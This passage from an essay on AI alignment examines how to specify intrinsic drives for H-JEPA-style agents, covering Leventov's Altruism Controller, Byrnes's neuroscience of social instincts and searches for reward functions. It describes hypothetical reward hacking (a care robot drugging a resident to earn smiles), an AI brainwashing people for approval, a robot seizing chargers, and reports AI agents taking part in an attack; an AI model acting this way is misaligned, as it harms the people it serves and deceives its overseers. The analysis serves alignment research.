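Roman Leventov's *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (2023) tries to repair the design and answers Byrnes's worry that an agent with both selfish and social drives would be conflicted. Leventov thinks some ambivalence may be useful, because a completely obedient robot could be dangerous in the wrong hands. To keep the selfish drives from dominating unnoticed, he proposes an "Altruism Controller", a module that learns how much of a plan's appeal usually comes from social drives and how much from drives for power, resources or novelty. The normal balance depends on the situation. Saving energy may reasonably dominate when a robot plans an arm movement, while its plan for a whole day should depend mainly on the people around it. When the balance is unusual, the controller makes the agent reconsider at a higher level or triggers the configurator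 to change how the agent plans.

Suppose that social terms normally supply 80% of the score for a care robot's daily plan. If a new plan gets only 30% from them because it involves taking over all the chargers in the building, the controller will intervene. This would be a useful check on the instrumental behaviour at the start of Byrnes's argument. But the plan to drug the resident gets 39 points from her smiles over 40 steps. If it gets 1 more point from saving energy, its social share is 39/40, or 97.5%, and the controller will not intervene, because it compares the sizes of the terms without checking whether the social terms measure what they should.

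To address that problem, Leventov suggests adding parts to the critic that judge whether a plan respects ethics, psychology, the scientific method and other disciplines as humans understand them. He acknowledges that people disagree about these disciplines, that the project would be enormous, and that a trained network might not be able to learn them. In a comment, Byrnes says that even if only one person's opinion mattered, he would still have no idea what code to write.

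Leventov replied with a concrete procedure in *Aligning an H-JEPA agent via training* (Leventov, 2023). It starts with a powerful language model that is given approved textbooks on ethics, rationality, physics and other subjects. For each of a huge number of imaginary situations, the model writes a plan, criticises it using one textbook after another, and revises it until the plan stops changing. The H-JEPA agent then learns to produce plans in its own embedding space that match the written plans and their explanations. The language model's instructions include the agent's needs, such as a safe operating temperature, along with the textbooks.

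This scheme removes the cost module. Leventov also drops the Altruism Controller, because he now thinks splitting a plan's value into selfish and social parts was unprincipled. He rightly objects to LeCun's sum of costs because, if the agent's destruction has an infinite cost, as is common, no benefit to people can outweigh it, and the agent will never sacrifice itself to save someone.

Leventov specifies what an engineer should build, which LeCun's paper does not. But he assumes a language model that already gives reliably good advice, and he admits that this assumption may seem contrived. His procedure also doesn't solve Byrnes's problem of unfamiliar situations, because the language model could misjudge a new case and the agent could misapply what it learned. Language models have improved enormously since 2023, so such a teacher is easier to imagine now. But 700 of OpenAI's agents took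 part in the Hugging Face attack, even though they were also language models and such models know a great deal about ethics.

### How a brain might do it

Brains have a version of the same problem. A person learns the concepts "sister" and "funeral", so the genome cannot contain a rule that refers to the neurons that will represent them. Yet the news of a sister's death causes grief. Some inherited mechanism must connect innate reactions to learned concepts. Neuroscientists call the difficulty of explaining this mechanism the symbol grounding problem.

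*Neuroscience of human social instincts* (Byrnes, 2024) divides the brain into two parts. The "Learning Subsystem", which includes the cortex, starts out nearly blank and learns from experience. The "Steering Subsystem", mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains fixed circuits for the innate drives. The Steering Subsystem resembles LeCun's intrinsic cost. LeCun compared the intrinsic cost to the amygdala, but Byrnes puts the amygdala in the Learning Subsystem, which would make it more like the trainable critic.

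Byrnes explains the connection with a fear of spiders:

1. A fixed circuit in the brainstem reacts to a simple pattern, such as something small that skitters. It is crude. It may react to a centipede and miss a spider that keeps still.
2. Each reaction serves as a training label for a learned predictor, which finds out which of the brain's concepts tend to accompany it. Afterwards, the words "there's a spider behind you" are enough to cause alarm.
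3. The reaction also pulls attention to the spider, so that the predictor links the alarm to spiders and not to whatever the person was daydreaming about.

For social drives, the fixed circuits respond to faces, voices, touch and ways of walking. Together they switch on a signal that roughly means "thinking of another person", and a learned predictor can later switch it on when nobody is there. Byrnes proposes that this signal briefly turns attention away from one's own bodily sensations. Any feeling the cortex produces at that moment then comes from imagining the other person, so the steering circuits can treat it as the other person's feeling. A further circuit makes a friend's pleasure rewarding and a friend's distress unpleasant.

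The scheme suggests how a fixed cost could keep up with a changing embedding. Frozen face and voice detectors could keep labelling a robot's experience while a predictor relearned how the robot's embeddings represent people. This would be the recalibration method with a detector in place of the person who labels pictures. Engineers could probably build this much now, since face and speech detectors are common, but it would detect only that somebody is there, not what they feel.

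The evidence for the mechanism is uneven. Byrnes is very confident about the brain's division into learning and steering, the fixed sensory circuits and the learned predictors. He feels "pretty good" about the roles of attention and imagined feelings, but calls the specific social circuits speculative and oversimplified at best. He can only guess where in the hypothalamus the signal for other people might be, though he suggests an experiment to find the cells that detect faces and trace their outputs. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* endorses the division into learning and steering but does not test the social part of his account.

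### Would the same circuit work in a machine?

In Byrnes's account, people understand another's grief partly by producing something like it themselves, so a robot would also need a substitute for those feelings. LeCun's robot senses overloaded joints and a low battery, which are a poor basis for simulating grief. In the 2026 notes, Byrnes considers either giving an AI emotions resembling ours or letting it learn about emotions from video, then having engineers find the relevant concepts in its network and label them. He leans towards the second method, but engineers would again have to choose between freezing the labels and updating them. Both methods would benefit from a detailed working model of human emotions, which does not exist.

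Even if engineers overcame all this and copied the circuit, the agent could still ignore what people want for their lives. Byrnes calls the circuit's basic effect "Sympathy Reward". He thinks that a powerful AI with only this reward would ruthlessly pursue human pleasure. That would bring back the problem of the heroin drips, even if the detector read every feeling correctly.

Byrnes thinks a second effect of the same circuit holds this back in humans. People also enjoy being thought well of, which he calls "Approval Reward", and over time this develops into pride in being honest or helpful. But approval also has shortcuts, since a very powerful AI could brainwash people into admiring it. Byrnes is unsure how much human decency depends on the risk of getting caught, which such an AI might not face. He is hopeful that pride in one's own honesty can survive without that risk, though only in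 certain kinds of setup.

The circuit also does not reliably pick out people. Someone can feel nothing for a stranger and a good deal for a teddy bear, and an AI that copied this could leave some people out or spend resources on the welfare of toys. Byrnes would leave spite out of the AI and make sympathy strong enough to have an effect without overwhelming everything else, but he does not know how strong that is. He has worked on the problem full-time for years and says he expects his current favourite plan to fail.

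Human kindness shows that fixed circuits can attach concern to concepts a brain learns later, even one as abstract as another person's happiness. But it doesn't show that the same circuits would produce concern in a machine with a different body, no childhood and far more power than the people around it. Even in humans, the results include cruelty and indifference as well as compassion. Byrnes has guessed that the human equivalent of the intrinsic cost would take hundreds of lines of pseudocode, or perhaps a few thousand. Evolution produced the human version without anyone having to write it down, and nobody knows what those lines would be.

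## Could the drives be found by search instead of written by hand?

LeCun's rule forbids changing the intrinsic cost only during the agent's life, so the function could still be found beforehand by trial and error, which is roughly how evolution gave animals hunger and pain. Instead of writing a formula for each drive, a designer would write a way to score an agent's whole life, and a computer would try many sets of drives until it found one that produced high-scoring lives.

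### A hardwired controller

In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, from March 2026, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik propose a search of this kind. Their agent has two learning systems. System A learns by observing, and could be a world model such as a JEPA. System B learns by acting, through planning or trial and error. System M (for "meta-control") controls which of the two runs, what data each receives and when each learns. Systems A and B change throughout the agent's life, while System M follows a fixed table of rules for when to explore, plan or act.

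System M does not process camera images itself. It receives a small number of signals, which come from

- the agent's own knowledge, such as prediction error, uncertainty and novelty;
- built-in detectors for important situations, such as a looming object, a height or a direct gaze;
- the body, such as energy level and pain.

It responds by connecting and disconnecting the other parts, which lets it replay a memory, switch from habit to planning, or supply an internal reward. In the animal examples that Dupoux and colleagues collect, pain interrupts every goal-directed plan and triggers a quick reaction, and hunger increases exploration. Pain has more power here than in LeCun's 2022 equations, where it was one number in a sum and a good enough task result could outweigh it.

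The built-in detectors could also avoid the problem of a changing embedding if they worked on raw sensor data. For example, an infant's preference for faces is essentially a preference for a dark T shape on a white background. But the examples include no detector for another person's joy.

Dupoux and colleagues call System M a blueprint and think that fully autonomous learning across many domains is probably decades away. *TFGN* (2026) claims to present the first version of their framework at the scale of a large language model. That claim concerns the loop in which prediction errors control when the network updates itself within a single lifetime, not the search for a good controller.

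### Two nested problems

The search starts from a set of numbers φ, which plays the part of a genome. It specifies System M and the initial state of the two learning systems:

A[0], B[0], M = Init(φ)

The inner problem is the agent's life. At each step i, the learning systems update themselves from experience, under the control of the fixed M:

A[i+1], B[i+1] = Update(M, A[i], B[i], environment)

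The outer problem is to choose the genome whose life turns out best:

φ* = the φ that minimises L(A[0], …, A[K]; B[0], …, B[K])

K is the last step of the agent's life, and L is the outer objective. Dupoux and colleagues call L a fitness function, but their formula minimises it, so lower values are better. People write L and build the environments, and the search finds everything else. An intrinsic cost could be part of φ, since System M can supply rewards and stays fixed throughout the agent's life.

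They argue that learning by action depends on well-specified rewards, which are "rarely available in naturalistic settings". Their scheme removes the need to write a reward for every moment of an agent's life, but it still requires a score at the end, and they do not propose one.

### Drives that emerged in small worlds

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, had already defined a similar search for rewards. They start with a learning agent, a collection of environments and a fitness function F, which scores the history of a complete life. The optimal reward function is then

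r* = the r that maximises the average of F(history of an agent that learns from r)

with the average taken over the environments. The agent never sees F, and r* need not resemble it.

In their first experiment, an agent lived for 75,000 steps on a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. Fitness rose by one for every step on which the agent was not hungry. Water added nothing, but a thirsty agent could not eat. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned a number to every combination of hunger and thirst. The best one was

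| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The search found a drive for water although the fitness function counted only food. Fitness peaked when thirst lowered a hungry agent's reward by 0.04 per step, the difference between the two numbers in the top row. Some agents with other reward functions avoided thirst far more of the time but ate too rarely.

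The bottom row is odd because a fed agent gets twice as much reward when it is thirsty. The agent was rarely in either of those states, so their values had little effect on which function the search selected. A designer who froze this function would also keep the odd values.

In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010), Singh, Lewis and colleagues applied the method to an agent that plans with a learned model. They hid a worm at the end of one of three corridors. When the agent ate it, another appeared at the end of a different corridor. The agent could not see the worm from a distance, and its flawed model kept predicting food where it had eaten before. When rewarded only for eating, the agent usually got stuck and ate an average of 1.1 worms in a life of 10,000 steps. An agent that moved at random ate 60.5. The planning agent ate 408.7 with the best reward function, which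 gave a weight of 0.147 to eating and 0.989 to actions the agent had not recently taken in the same place.

This is a curiosity drive, and it worked because it made up for the faulty model. Sorg, Singh and Lewis argue more generally in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* that well-chosen internal rewards can compensate for an agent's limits. If so, a drive found for one world model may be wrong for a better one, and the designer may have to repeat the search after upgrading the model. The researchers also supplied the measure of recency themselves, because they expected it to help, and the search set only its weight.

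### A reward network trained across lifetimes

In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2019), Zheng, Oh and colleagues replaced the table of numbers with a neural network that reads the agent's whole history and outputs a reward. In each simulated life, a new agent with random initial behaviour learned from that reward. The outer training then adjusted the reward network to increase the total task reward the agent earned over its life.

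In one grid world, the agent had 200 attempts to find and revisit a hidden goal. The network rewarded the agent for visiting new places until it found the goal, then for returning to it. In another grid world, the values of two objects swapped every 250 attempts. Shortly before each swap, the network began to penalise the object the agent currently preferred, which made it easier for the agent to change its behaviour.

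The learned rewards also transferred to agents with reversed controls, added diagonal moves or a different learning algorithm. A rival method, RL², passed on behaviour instead of rewards. It did better when the controls stayed the same but adapted poorly when they were reversed. This supports LeCun's idea that an agent can usefully inherit drives, since what is worth pursuing may stay the same when the way to achieve it changes.

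However, the network's input history includes the task reward, so the learned drive still depends on someone supplying that reward throughout the agent's life. A robot in an ordinary building would have no one to supply it.

### Reward code from language models

A language model can propose a reward function by drawing on what people have already written about robots and physics. In *Eureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 the source code of a simulated task and a short description of the aim, and GPT-4 wrote reward functions as Python programs. The system trained a policy with each program, measured the policy's success, and sent GPT-4 the score along with a record of how each reward term had changed during training. GPT-4 then revised the best program. The system ran five separate searches for each task, each with five rounds of 16 programs, for a total of 400 programs per task.

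The resulting rewards matched or beat those of human experts on 24 of 29 tasks. Ma and colleagues describe this as outperforming experts on 83% of tasks, a figure that seems to include ties. When GPT-4 received only the task score instead of detailed feedback, the average result on the nine tasks of one benchmark fell by 28.6%.

Eureka is less useful for finding an intrinsic cost than these results suggest. Its reward programs read exact quantities from the simulator, such as an object's rotation or the positions of the fingertips, whereas a JEPA planner would need readouts to get them from an embedding. Each reward also serves a single task, such as spinning a pen, and the researchers supplied the measure of success that guided the search.

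They did test a substitute for that measure. For a simulated humanoid learning to run, a person watched the results and described in words what to change. A large majority of 20 other people preferred the resulting gait, even though it was slower. A designer might therefore be able to guide a search towards something people can recognise but cannot define, if someone watches enough of the results.

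Work in 2025 and 2026 has focused on making the search more efficient. *Beyond Scripted Search* (Li, Tan and Wang, 2026) describes REvolve as keeping a population of candidate rewards and RF-Agent as arranging them in a search tree. *R^2E* (2026) divides the search among an explorer, a guardian and an evolver. *EvoNav* (2026), which designs rewards for robot navigation, discards weak candidates using tests that need little compute before it trains full policies.

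Li and colleagues examined a tree-based search and found that 77% of its 684 candidate rewards neither improved on the best reward so far nor influenced a later proposal. Instead, they let a language model consult the full record of past trials and choose its own strategy. With the same number of trials, its rewards led to a mean success rate 29.9% above the average of the rival methods on ten tasks for two robot hands. The model cannot run the evaluator or alter the recorded scores, so it cannot cheat by changing its own scores directly.

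The outer measure is still the success rate or another score that comes with the task. RDA, a 2026 method that Li and colleagues mention, partly changes this by using a vision-language model to judge whether recorded behaviour matches the instructions. The search then depends on which behaviour that model rates as good.

### Costs inferred from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a cost from human behaviour. Ma and colleagues object that it needs expensive expert demonstrations and that the inferred cost is a black box. Another difficulty is that several costs can explain the same behaviour.

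Suppose a person repeatedly carries cups across a table with a hot plate in the middle, always taking a detour that adds 20 centimetres. If the inferred cost is path length plus a heat penalty, the penalty must be worth at least 20 centimetres. The demonstrations do not show whether the person would go two metres out of their way to avoid the plate. A penalty for crossing the middle of the table explains the movements just as well, but if someone moved the plate to the edge, a robot with that penalty might carry the cup straight over it. Demonstrations with the plate in other places would expose the mistake, but someone would have to think of recording them.

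LeCun assigns inferred costs to the trainable critic, but his rule that the intrinsic cost must be immutable does not require this. A designer could infer a cost before the robot started operating, freeze it and install it in the intrinsic cost. Bodily drives are poor candidates, since a human demonstrator has no battery or motor temperatures to protect. Social drives are more promising. A nurse's behaviour can show how much a patient's comfort matters compared with the schedule, even if nobody can define comfort. But fatigue and supervision also affect how nurses behave. A cost based on the supervisor's approval might fit the recordings as well as one based on the patient's pain, yet lead to very different behaviour when no supervisor was there.

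### The price of a lifetime

Dupoux and colleagues warn that the outer search gets only one data point from a whole life and would need millions of simulated lives. Even a tiny world can require this many. In another experiment by Singh and colleagues, the agent lived for 20,000 steps and could get food only by opening closed boxes. They tested each of 54,000 reward functions in 200 environments, for a total of 10.8 million lives and 216 billion steps. They also repeated the tests with different settings of the learning algorithm.

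In this example, the formulas for a robot's drives are already written, and the designer searches only for their weights. Each weight can take five values, and the designer tests every combination for one simulated week in each of 20 buildings. A thousand computers each run one of these week-long lives at a time. The table compares a simulation that runs 100 times faster than real time with one in which the robot acts once per simulated second and needs 16 seconds of real time to plan each action, as V-JEPA 2-AC did.

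| Drives | Combinations | Lives | Time at 100 times real speed | Time with 16 seconds of planning per action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 4 in the minimal module | 625 | 12,500 | 21 hours | 3.8 years |
| The 11 on LeCun's list | 49 million | 977 million | 187 years | 300,000 years |

Tuning four weights is feasible if the planner is fast. The figures for eleven drives are far too high, because a good search method would not test every combination. But they exclude the compute needed to retrain the encoder and world model in every life. They also apply only if the formulas already exist, whereas the search that Dupoux and colleagues propose would have to find the controller and the starting state of both learning systems as well.

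Early tests that take little compute, like EvoNav's, could save much of this time but would miss drives whose benefits appear late. In one version of the box experiment, there was no food during the first half of the agent's life. The best reward function still rewarded opening boxes from the start, so the agent had already learned to open them when food appeared. A test that stopped halfway would have given every reward function a score of zero. Zheng and colleagues faced a similar difficulty because tracing a reward's effects through thousands of updates took too much computation. They traced a limited number of updates and trained a second network to estimate the reward from the rest of the agent's life. This worked on grids, but the estimate adds another possible source of error.

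Searching for drives could also cause moral harm. Dupoux and colleagues point out that signals which work like pain or fear raise an unresolved question about the moral status of agents that have them. If such agents can suffer, a search would create millions of them, many with badly chosen drives.

### Scoring a good life

Counting worms is easy, and a benchmark for robot hands comes with a success rate, but a care robot would need an outer score that covered the wellbeing of the people it lived with. That score is in some ways easier to write than an intrinsic cost, because it can use information the robot never has, such as a doctor's report or an interview with each resident at the end of the week. It also doesn't have to be computed from an embedding or for every plan the robot considers.

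But a search over millions of lives can't rely on interviews with real residents, so it needs simulated ones, and someone has to program what pleases and hurts them. If a simulated resident reports a good week whenever she has smiled a lot, the search will favour drives that lead the robot to give her a euphoric drug. The problem of defining joy would move from the intrinsic cost to the simulator. A language model could play the resident, but the search would then select drives based on the model's answers instead of a real resident's.

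Even with a good outer score, the drives the search finds are only proxies for it. Dupoux and colleagues discuss this risk as "alignment hacking". Evolution selected animals for reproduction, but their daily behaviour follows other signals, such as the pleasure of play, and a mismatch between those signals and the environment can end in addiction or self-harm. The curiosity drive from the worm experiment could fail in a milder way. Suppose a new worm always appeared where the agent had just eaten the last one, letting it eat at every step. Eating would earn it only 0.147 per step, while an action it had not taken in the same place for ten steps would earn about 0.89. The agent would probably spend most of its life wandering the corridors and miss most of the worms.

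*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests that some drives could offset one another's typical failures. Dupoux and colleagues suggest auditing System M and keeping the ability to intervene in it. Both ideas would help with failures that somebody notices, although intervening in System M conflicts with LeCun's ban on outside modification.

Rare dangers are harder, because the search maximises an average. Suppose a fear of fire makes a robot take unnecessary detours that lose it one point per life, but saves it 500 points in the one life in a thousand when there is a fire. On average the fear gains half a point and loses one, so the search will remove it. With 200 test environments, there is also an 82% chance that none contains a fire, in which case the fear only loses points. The designer could put fires in more of the simulated buildings or make the damage count for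 more, but they would have to think of fire in advance and decide how bad it is, as they would if writing the drive by hand.
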